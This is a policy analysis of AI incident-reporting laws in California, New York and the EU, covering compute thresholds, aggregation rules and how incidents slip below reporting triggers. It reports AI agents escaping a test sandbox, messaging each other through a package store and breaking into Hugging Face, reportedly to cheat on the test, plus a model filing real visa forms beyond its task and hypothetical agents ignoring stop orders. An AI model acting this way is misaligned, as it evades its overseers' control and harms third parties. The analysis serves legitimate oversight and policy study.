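The simplest way to split a training run would be to call each stage a separate project. After pretraining, the main run, developers usually fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. In the example, a reinforcement learning stage of 5 × 10^24 operations would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^26, but neither stage would reach the threshold if counted separately.

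California's law prevents this with an aggregation rule. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the definition, which counts compute from the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes. Unlike the rule for adding up cash deposits, which covers a single day, this rule has no time limit, so a developer that keeps improving a model for two years must keep adding the compute it uses to the total.

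The EU AI Act bases its compute threshold on "cumulative" computation, and its explanatory text mentions pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under the Commission's guidelines, everything the provider does to a model after the start of its main pretraining run is treated as part of the same model. Giving the model a new name or version number therefore doesn't reset the count.

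Neither law adds together the compute used for different models that share a base. If a developer pretrains a base with 8 × 10^25 operations and makes two products from it, each with another 1.5 × 10^25, it has used 1.1 × 10^26 in all, but each product's total is only 9.5 × 10^25, so California's law covers neither. This is a normal way to build specialised models, and it would be odd to treat it as evasion without other evidence.

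### Using a large model to train a small one

Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a process called distillation. The small model can be far more capable than its own training compute would suggest, because much of the compute behind its abilities was used to train the larger model.

Suppose training the large model, or teacher, took 3 × 10^26 operations and training the small one, or student, takes 2 × 10^25. California's definition does not mention distillation, and on the most natural reading the student is not a frontier model. The developer is still covered because it trained the teacher, even if it never releases that model, but the student could be the product that millions of people use.

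The EU counts at least part of the teacher's work, because generating synthetic data counts towards the total. Producing text takes about two operations per active parameter per token. A teacher with a trillion active parameters that writes 5 trillion tokens of training data therefore uses

*2 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^12) = 10^25*

operations, which is the whole EU threshold before the student's own training begins. The operations that went into training the teacher are harder to bring within the EU wording, which refers to generating the data.

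New York's legislature tried to address this directly in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The added rule still relied on a threshold, but a developer would have found it harder to avoid both thresholds. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's.

### Separate companies

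A group of companies could also divide its revenue or its training among several legal entities. California addresses the division of revenue by counting a developer's revenue "together with its affiliates", and it defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another. A technology company with $50 billion in sales therefore can't avoid the large-developer duties by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales of its own.

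Control, though, is a standard rather than a bright-line rule, so an investor that owns 30 percent of a laboratory and supplies all its chips may or may not control it. The revenue test also misses laboratories funded by investment, which can spend billions on training before they sell anything. And because the test is based on revenue from the previous calendar year, a developer that first passes $500 million in March does not become a large developer until the following January. All of these situations can arise without any attempt to avoid the law.

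The affiliate wording applies only to revenue, which may leave a gap for compute. Suppose one company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a sister company adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 seems to make it a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet that definition, and neither company used that much itself.

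This wording sensibly keeps a university that spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning somebody else's frontier model from being classed as a frontier developer. Even under this wording, a court might attribute the first company's computing to the second if the same executives planned both stages. Still, extending the affiliate wording to compute would close the gap without affecting the university.

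The EU's definition of a provider includes a company that has a model developed for it and sells it under its own name, so a company can't escape the definition by hiring a sister company to do the training. Under the Commission's guidelines, an independent company that modifies an existing model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

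The one-third rule spares the many businesses that make small changes to other companies' models. But it also creates a new cutoff based on training compute, which is a poor guide to what a modification does. For example, a company could remove a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the original compute.

### Anthropic's models below 10^26

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That puts them below California's compute threshold. Kaplan added that outside estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

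Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong. The low totals therefore do not come from leaving out later training stages.

Kaplan's explanation is algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as reaching the same level of capability with less training compute, through better algorithms and data. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a model that now takes C operations will drop below a threshold T after

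*ln(C ÷ T) ÷ ln(r) years*

Estimates of r vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites research that found a rate of about 3 for pretraining between 2012 and 2023, and itself estimates 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025, including training done after pretraining. The higher figures measure how quickly developers can match a capability that already exists, and depend on fitting a trend line to the most efficient models. The table applies these rates to a capability that now takes 3 × 10^26 operations.

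| Yearly fall in compute needed | Below 10^26 after | Below 10^25 after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 months | 37 months |
| 16 times | 5 months | 15 months |
| 60 times | 3 months | 10 months |

Even at the slowest rate, a capability that California's law covers today could be outside the law's definition in a year without anyone trying to avoid the law.

Reinforcement learning can also raise capability with little extra pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), citing Kaplan's article, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities despite having almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan warns that limiting pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. The California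 and EU thresholds do not create that incentive, because both count compute from every stage of training.

Anthropic probably didn't keep its totals low to avoid reporting. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour and the chip speeds used above, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, so a company that could train an equally good model with half as many would save about $70 million. That is a far stronger reason to use less compute than avoiding a possible $1 million fine or the work of filing reports. According to backslashN, Anthropic also said that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. A developer trying to escape the threshold would want to stop just below it, and would be unlikely to volunteer the figure afterwards.

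### What falls out of coverage

Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer, since one model above 10^26 is enough and the company's revenue is far above $500 million. In the same LessWrong thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov read Kaplan's wording as consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold. Nesov is an outsider, but his inference is reasonable because Kaplan wrote "most" and not "all".

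SB 53 requires a developer to report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models, but only encourages it to report those involving its other models.

| Training operations | Must the developer report a qualifying incident in California? | In the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 × 10^25 | No, though the law encourages a developer with another model above 10^26 to report | Yes |
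| 5 × 10^24 | No, with the same encouragement | Only if the Commission has designated the model |

Many of the Claude models could be in the middle row. If one of them caused an incident as serious as any SB 53 describes, the law would not require Anthropic to report it to California. Anthropic would have to report it in the EU, unless "considerably less" means below 10^25 and the Commission had not designated the model. A company whose models were all in the middle row would have no duties under SB 53, however large its revenue.

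Lowering the American threshold would bring these models back under the reporting laws. But in November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that it would burden smaller developers and compared it with leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times higher. The concern about smaller developers is fair, but Kaplan's statement four days later weakens the comparison, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than ten times the proposed threshold.

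SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute works fairly well for advance notice but badly for outside verification, since outsiders have been overestimating Anthropic's compute. The legislature would have to pass any change, whereas the European Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's limited reach, but says the law's value will depend on whether California keeps the definition of "frontier" current.

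In November the state also published wider proposals in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and broader incident reporting. Standards that applied to every company would make the compute threshold less important, though a duty to report incidents could still depend on it.

### No evidence of bunching so far

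No published study has shown that models bunch just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations. This is weak evidence that developers are not avoiding the thresholds, because bunching would be hard to detect when few models come near either number and most developers do not publish their training compute.

Outside estimates are too rough to fill the gap. Nesov first guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train. After Kaplan's statement, he revised his assumptions to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 by the standard formula. The two guesses differ by a factor of four and fall on opposite sides of California's threshold. With errors that large, even if models did cluster at 9 × 10^25, estimates of their compute would be spread across the whole range a researcher would need to examine.

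The EU is better placed than California to look for bunching below its compute threshold. Most providers of general-purpose models, including those below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, must document their training compute and give the figure to the Commission's AI Office on request. The office could therefore collect totals from both sides of the threshold as more models approach it. California has no equivalent record for developers whose models all stay below 10^26 operations.

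## How AI incidents can fall below notification triggers

Even if a law covers both the developer and the model, the developer has to report an incident only if it meets the law's definition of a reportable event. AI laws define these events with a mix of numbers, categories and terms that require judgement, so an alarming incident may not be reportable. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted about two and a half days, but California said it was below the reporting threshold.

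### What counts in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The table shows which parts of each definition depend on a number, a category or a judgement.

| Incident | Number | Category | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission | None | A death or bodily injury results | Whether the access caused the injury |
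| A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The model did one of three listed things | What is a "single incident", and whether the risk was "foreseeable and material" |
| The developer loses control of a model | None | A death or bodily injury results | What counts as losing control |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None | It happens outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour | What is deceptive, and whether it shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk |

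Weights are a model's parameters, so anyone who steals them has a working copy of the model.

A risk can count as catastrophic only if the model does one of three listed things. It must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

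SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion matter directly for only one of the four kinds of incident. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it if the model breaks one person's arm, but probably doesn't have to if the model destroys $900 million of property without hurting anyone, unless the model also deceived the developer.

The enacted text mentions only death and bodily injury as results that make a loss of control reportable, but summaries of the law often get this wrong. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, lists loss of property among these results. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, refers to "injuries or damages".

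It is also unclear how much harm a catastrophic risk must cause to have "materialised". Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and attacks a power grid. The attack could have killed 200 people, but engineers stop it after it does $3 million of damage. On the most natural reading, the catastrophe did not materialise, and the developer does not have to report the attack. One could also argue that the risk materialised when the attack began and that any resulting harm is enough. The first reading leaves out near misses, which are often the most useful events for a safety regulator to hear about.

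### Reporting duties in New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Gluck finds that New York defines a critical safety incident exactly as California does but sets a much shorter deadline.

| Law | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the critical safety incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe it has |
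| California and New York, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovering that risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | Becoming aware of the incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |

The EU's definition of a serious incident contains no numbers. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

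- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Apart from a death, all of these take judgement.

Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. The European Commission published draft guidance on the article for consultation in September 2025. In November, it proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 until December 2027 or later.

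The duty on general-purpose models is more relevant to companies like OpenAI, and has applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice sets more precise deadlines for these models, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission's power to fine providers of these models began on August 2, 2026, a few weeks after the OpenAI incident.

### How California narrowed its definition

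The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required developers to report many more incidents than the version Governor Gavin Newsom signed into law that September. The table compares the law with the draft's wording, as given in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

| Part of the definition | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
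| Access to or theft of weights | Reportable without any harm | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to "rights in money or property" | Only death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable whenever it happens outside a test designed to elicit it | Only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| People harmed in a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |
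| Events that count together | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "Single incident" |
| Cyberattacks | The model can "conduct or assist in" one | The model carries one out with no meaningful human oversight |

Only the change from 100 people to 50 made the definition broader.

In its later analysis, from September 11, the committee says that the bill's supporters narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". The changes it lists include limiting some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. It also notes that the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. It gives no specific reason for dropping "scheme, or course of conduct".

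The case for requiring harm is reasonable. Attackers probe large AI companies constantly, and under the July draft an employee who opened a file of weights without permission might have triggered a report. But stolen weights are dangerous because of what the thief can do with them later. By the time someone is hurt, the state may have lost months when it could have warned others or helped find the thief.

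A trace of the broader wording remains in the enacted law's whistleblower provisions, which have their own definition of a critical safety incident. That definition includes weight theft that results only in property damage. It affects which employees the law protects, but not what a developer has to report. An employee could therefore be responsible for managing the risk of an incident that the company would not have to report.

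### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the tests ran in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full capabilities.

The models ran as agents, which can take many steps without a human. In May, agents used Artifactory, a store for software packages inside OpenAI's network, to send one another messages. In early July, agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. Later that month, they exploited a different, previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, they were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on the test.

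In November, the California Attorney General's Office filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, alleging that hundreds of agents took part. OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended.

The attack fits two items on SB 53's list of dangerous conduct, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm fell short, with no known injuries and no sign of damage near $1 billion. Pho reports that the state concluded the attack did not meet the threshold, and insufficient harm is the most likely reason.

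The remaining possible trigger is deception. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and the exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill rather than whether the agents would deceive OpenAI. But exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deceptive. Even if it were, someone would have to judge whether it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A cautious company might have reported the attack on this ground, but a company could also have reasonably argued that it didn't have to.

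Nothing suggests that OpenAI arranged or described the attack to avoid SB 53. It disclosed the attack publicly, and Herbosch (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it also told the EU's AI Office. The attack went unreported under California law because of how the legislature defined a reportable incident.

Pho writes that Wiener blames Newsom for vetoing SB 1047, a broader bill, in 2024 and signing a narrower one a year later. But the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have been enough to make the Hugging Face intrusion reportable. That draft covered a loss of control that caused any damage to rights in money or property, and Hugging Face must have spent something on investigating the intrusion and repairing its systems. A lawyer could dispute whether such costs count as damage to property, but the amount at issue would have been a few thousand dollars rather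 than a billion.

The same attack was reportable in the EU, according to Herbosch, though future ones may not be. The Act's wording suggests at least two ways an attack could fall outside the reporting rules. It might do no serious harm to property and break no law protecting fundamental rights. Or it might involve only a research model that the company never meant to put on the EU market, so the company could argue that the duty on general-purpose models does not apply.

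### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI wanted the law to go beyond reporting and require companies to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stricter cybersecurity requirements.

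Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, pointed out that large companies can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than their competitors. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that has already paid for safeguards has an interest in making its rivals pay too. The proposal may still be a good one, and OpenAI may also have believed in it.

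More importantly, monitoring might have helped OpenAI find out about the Hugging Face attack sooner, but the company still would not have had to tell California, because monitoring does not change what counts as a critical safety incident. The request also came nine days after OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare break-in and almost three weeks before the company told Australia about it. The people who wrote the request may not have known about the break-in, but the timing shows that a company can detect an incident without telling the people affected.

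### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

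Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). On the day of the suit, the company also announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. Pusateri's point is relevant to whether OpenAI is worse than its rivals, but if they have the same problem, that is not a good reason for California to know less about it.

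California alleges more than 80 losses of control and accuses OpenAI of withholding details about them. Mills says OpenAI never disclosed at least 80 incidents, but this cannot be right for all of them, because Mills's count includes the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed in July.

Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53's penalty provision, possibly because few or none of the incidents were reportable. Under SB 53, OpenAI could lose control of its agents 80 times without having to report any of the incidents, as long as nobody was hurt, the damage stayed below $1 billion and the agents did not deceive the company in the way the law describes.

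The choice of law also affects the possible fines. Mills gives the maximum under the unfair competition law as $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the maximum would be

*80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000*

Under SB 53, failing to report 80 qualifying incidents could cost up to $80 million, though a court might count violations differently. Bonta mainly wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

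California obtained the figure of 80 through an investigation, and the state's incident statistics would not have included it. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly totals of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but it can only count what people report to it. A low total could mean that little went wrong or that most of what went wrong was outside the definition.

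### Thirty firms and one faulty agent

Losses from the Hugging Face attack were far below $1 billion, but larger losses might also escape the threshold if they are spread across many victims. In a hypothetical example, 30 firms use the same agent, built on a frontier model. The agent develops a fault, ignores instructions to stop and corrupts every firm's data, causing losses of $40 million per firm and $1.2 billion in total.

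Whether the developer has to report this depends on what SB 53 means by a "single incident", which the law does not define.

| What counts as one incident | Number of incidents | Largest loss | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything caused by the same fault | 1 | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Each wave of failures, if 15 firms are hit in March and 15 in May | 2 | $600 million | No |
| The damage to each firm | 30 | $40 million | No |

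The best argument for counting one incident is that SB 53 ties the incident to what the model did and does not mention the number of victims. The law also requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, and the legislature surely wanted events like a fault that costs $1.2 billion to be reported.

The best argument for counting 30 separate incidents comes from the drafting history. The legislature removed the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have grouped connected events together, and a developer could argue that the removal must have had a purpose. A court would probably still treat a fault that hit all 30 firms on one night as a single incident, but the developer would have a much better case if each firm's agent failed separately over several months.

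Unlike someone splitting a bank deposit, the developer does not choose how many firms the fault affects. But it controls how it records the damage, and could open 30 separate support cases without adding up the losses. It may not know the total. SB 53 does not require the firms to tell the developer or the state what they lost, although anyone may send the state a report.

Before adding up the losses, the developer would also have to decide whether the conduct qualifies. The agent in the example ignored instructions to stop, so it arguably evaded its users' control. If it had instead misunderstood an instruction and deleted the wrong files, it would have done none of the three things on the law's list. The developer would have nothing to report as a catastrophe, even if a single firm had lost the entire $1.2 billion.

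The total also depends on what counts as property damage. SB 53 includes intangible property, which probably covers corrupted data, but excludes losses in the value of shares. If $7 million of each firm's $40 million was a fall in the value of shares it owned, the qualifying loss would be 30 × $33 million, or $990 million. The law doesn't specify whether lost sales count.

The limit of 50 people has the same weakness. Suppose a criminal group uses expert help from a model to carry out three chemical attacks a month apart, each seriously injuring 20 people. The attacks injure 60 people in all, but each one falls below the limit. The old wording would have made it much easier to treat the three attacks as one scheme.

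Splitting does not help if the developer lost control of the model and someone was hurt, because a single bodily injury makes the incident reportable. It also helps less in the EU, where a firm's $40 million loss could be serious harm to property by itself. The EU's definition would be easier to avoid if the harm were spread more thinly. If a faulty agent took $400 from each of three million people, the total would again be $1.2 billion, but a company could argue that no individual loss was serious.

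### Calling an incident something else

A developer could record a loss of control as a test result, a software vulnerability or misuse by a customer. Each description might be true, which makes it hard to tell whether the developer chose it honestly or to avoid notification.

SB 53 gives developers only limited room to dismiss an incident as a test result. Its exception for tests covers only deception that the test was designed to elicit. If a model secretly disables its monitoring software during an ordinary programming test, the developer can't use the exception, because the test was meant to measure programming. But developers design and describe their own tests, so a developer could describe all its tests as designed to find any kind of bad behaviour, including deception. A dated test plan written before the incident would help show whether that description was true.

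The reporting rule for loss of control has no exception for tests. If an agent escapes from a test and injures someone, the developer has to report it. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was connected with the developer's internal use of a model.

It is harder to rule out that a company would classify an incident as a vulnerability. The Hugging Face attack depended on an unknown flaw in Artifactory, and a company's security team might naturally record such an event as a flaw that it found and fixed. SB 53 does not exempt incidents that involve a software flaw, so the label has no legal effect by itself, but it could keep the incident from reaching the staff who decide what to report. A company could also argue that it never lost control because it could shut the model down as soon as it noticed the attack. SB 53 does not define "loss of control",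 so it is uncertain whether that argument would succeed.

Misuse may be the most effective label for keeping an incident below the notification trigger. An attack counts as a cyberattack under SB 53 only if the model acted with no meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal directs a model to attack a chain of hospitals and approves each of its 40 steps. The attack causes $1.2 billion in damage but injures nobody. The developer can say that the attack is not reportable because a human was supervising. If the criminal read and chose each step, this is a fair reading of the law and not an evasion. If the criminal clicked "approve" 40 times without looking, the oversight was hardly meaningful, but the developer may have no way of knowing which happened.

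The July 2025 draft would have covered the hospital attack, because it included models that "assist in" a cyberattack. The enacted law still covers some misuse, such as a model giving expert help with a chemical or biological weapon, regardless of human involvement. The EU's definition is broader, because it includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. Under that definition, a company would still have to decide whether the system malfunctioned or worked as designed for a customer who misused it, and whether such misuse counts as an "incident".

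SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that knowingly gives the state a false description takes a legal risk. But the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and a company might never share a doubtful label from its private records with anyone.

A developer that does report has little obligation to keep the report accurate. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more after filing "may" file an amended report. If it tells the state that a loss of control injured one person, then finds out a month later that the incident injured 40, it does not have to send a correction.

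### Discovering incidents late

California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. Unlike the US rule on health-data breaches, the law has no reasonable-diligence test, so a developer has little reason to look through its test records promptly.

Suppose a company reviews its test logs twice a year. On January 10 an agent escapes from a test and disables a clinic's equipment, injuring a patient. The clinic never learns what caused the failure. On July 1 the company finds the escape during its review and links it to the injury.

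| Rule | Report due | Days after the incident |
|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days from discovery | July 16 | 187 |
| New York, 72 hours from reasonable belief | July 4 | 175 |
| 15 days from when weekly reviews would have found the incident, by January 17 at the latest | February 1 | 22 |

New York's much shorter deadline would bring the report forward by only 12 days, compared with more than five months under a diligence rule based on weekly log reviews. The last row is invented, and a court might not expect a company to check its logs every week.

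New York's wording is better at stopping another kind of delay, in which a company puts off formally deciding whether an incident qualifies. Waiting is risky because the deadline also runs from when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that it does. This assumes that the earlier moment counts, but the reference to reasonable belief would be pointless if a company could choose the later one.

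In California, a company could know about an event for months before it has to report anything. If it learns in March that an agent escaped, and in May that the escape injured someone, it probably discovers the critical safety incident in May. It has not missed a deadline, because until then it had no reason to think the event was reportable. But it has little incentive to ask the people affected whether anyone was hurt.

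The Hugging Face attack shows how hard it can be to establish when a company discovered an incident. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. It also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. A heading in OpenAI's technical report says that the company "detected the unexpected model behavior and investigated". Both could be true if OpenAI noticed something odd but didn't realise that its agents were attacking another company. If a law counts its deadline from discovery, the deadline could depend on whether discovery means noticing something odd or learning of the loss of control.

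Under the EU's Article 73, the deadline also runs, where applicable, from when the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident, so a company can't rely entirely on its own ignorance. This would help in the 30-firm example, since the firms would notice their corrupted data even if the developer did not. It would not help with an agent that escapes from a private test, because no customer is using it.

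SB 53 has one indirect safeguard against slow discovery. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents, and they can be fined for not following it. A company that promised continuous monitoring but checked its logs only twice a year could be fined even if it reported every incident within 15 days of finding it. However, companies write their own frameworks, and a company that promised only twice-yearly checks would be following its framework.

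## Drafting rules that are harder to avoid

The gaps in AI reporting laws have different causes, so no single change would close them all. Adding related losses together helps with a fault that costs 30 firms $40 million each, which a shorter deadline would not, but it doesn't help when a company reads its logs only twice a year. Drafters have to match each remedy to a method of avoidance, and nearly every remedy also increases the number of reports someone has to read.

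### Adding related events together

An aggregation rule counters splitting, but drafters must decide which events to count together. A recent case at Anthropic is a good test. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself.

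Suppose a law required a report after 15 unauthorised filings, and the model made 12 in May and 8 in August.

| What the law adds together | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filings within 30 days of each other | Two incidents, neither reportable | A pause of a few weeks resets the count |
| Everything one model does | One reportable incident | Unrelated mistakes count too |
| Filings with a common cause | One reportable incident | Somebody has to find the cause |

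Counting injuries by model alone would soon overwhelm the regulator. If a model has 100 million users and one in 20 million is seriously injured each month in connection with it, the developer passes California's 50-person limit within a year, even if the injuries are unrelated.

Common cause is the best of the three, because a regulator mostly wants to know whether one fault is doing a lot of damage. But the developer investigates the cause, and a developer that never finds one never has to add anything up. It would help if the law presumed that similar failures of the same model within, say, 90 days were one incident unless the developer showed that they had different causes. Even then, aggregation fails if the losses are spread across many companies and nobody sees all of them.

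### Anti-avoidance rules

Lawmakers can't foresee every way of dividing an event, so an anti-avoidance rule disregards any arrangement whose main purpose is to escape the threshold. David Weisbach's *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) makes a well-known case for such rules. A simple tax rule gives sensible results for common transactions and wrong results for a few rare ones. The errors would hardly matter if those transactions stayed rare, but taxpayers look for them and advisers sell them. Lawmakers then write a special rule for each, and the special rules have gaps too. Weisbach argued that if courts can disregard transactions designed to exploit a gap, the rare transactions stay rare and the main rule can stay simple.

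Tellers can still apply the one-day, $10,000 test for cash reporting by counting, because the structuring offence covers people who spread their deposits over a week to avoid a report.

The main objection is that people should be able to tell from a law's text what it requires of them. Nielsen (2021), in *Textualism Without Tax Shelters*, reports that judges who keep closely to statutory wording have increasingly rejected or limited anti-abuse doctrines because they worry that taxpayers can no longer rely on the law. *When the IRS Prefers Not to* accepts that clear lines almost always invite new tax planning, but argues that this is better than leaving legitimate planners in unfair uncertainty.

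This objection is serious when the uncertain person faces prison or a large tax bill, but much weaker when they only have to file a report. A company that isn't sure whether two failures count as one can file a notice and be safe. Drafters can meet most of the objection by separating the duty to report from the penalty. The law would add the pieces together whenever someone divided them mainly to avoid filing a notice, but fine only those who knew they had to report.

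However, a purpose test applies only to deliberate avoidance. Nothing suggests that OpenAI arranged the Hugging Face attack to fall below California's threshold, so an anti-avoidance rule would not have made it reportable. Purpose is also hard to prove without internal documents, which regulators usually get only after something else has made them suspicious.

### Several triggers and a backstop

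Understating and reclassifying incidents become harder when a law has several reporting triggers that depend on different facts. If a company can avoid any one trigger half the time, it can avoid three independent triggers only one time in eight. The triggers are not independent if the company's own logs decide all of them, so a better set would combine those logs with facts that a hospital or an insurer records. More triggers also produce more false alarms. If each one wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless events, three independent triggers together flag almost 6 percent.

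In October 2026 three US agencies drafted a useful trigger that doesn't depend on harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer explains that an event counts as a control incident if an agent, without instructions, does something significant that breaks through its operator's limits, whether or not this affects anybody else. The visa applications and the attack on Hugging Face both seem to qualify. A separate category covers near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

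The guidance excludes incidents that an adversary mainly caused, for example by prompt injection (planting instructions in text the model will read). This makes sense for research, because a tricked model has a different problem from one that acted unprompted. In a mandatory law, the exclusion would give companies a reason to blame an outsider. A reporting duty should cover both cases, and the investigation should determine the cause.

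"Significant" is a standard, so it can catch serious events that fall below every numerical threshold, much as suspicious activity reports do for cash. Its weakness is that the company decides whether its own events are significant. The US rule on health-data breaches reduces this problem by reversing the burden of proof. HHS presumes that any impermissible use or disclosure of patient data is a breach unless the organisation can demonstrate a low probability that the data was compromised. The organisation must consider at least what the data was, who received it, whether they actually viewed it and how far the risk has been reduced, and should keep its assessment on file.

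An AI law could similarly presume that any loss of control is serious. A company could still assess its own incident leniently, but only in a dated document that an investigator might later read.

### The two-tier health-breach rule

A graded duty replaces one large jump in obligations with smaller ones. The health-breach rule, for example, has two levels. The figures below for 2024 breaches come from HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*.

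| | Fewer than 500 people | 500 people or more |
|---|---|---|
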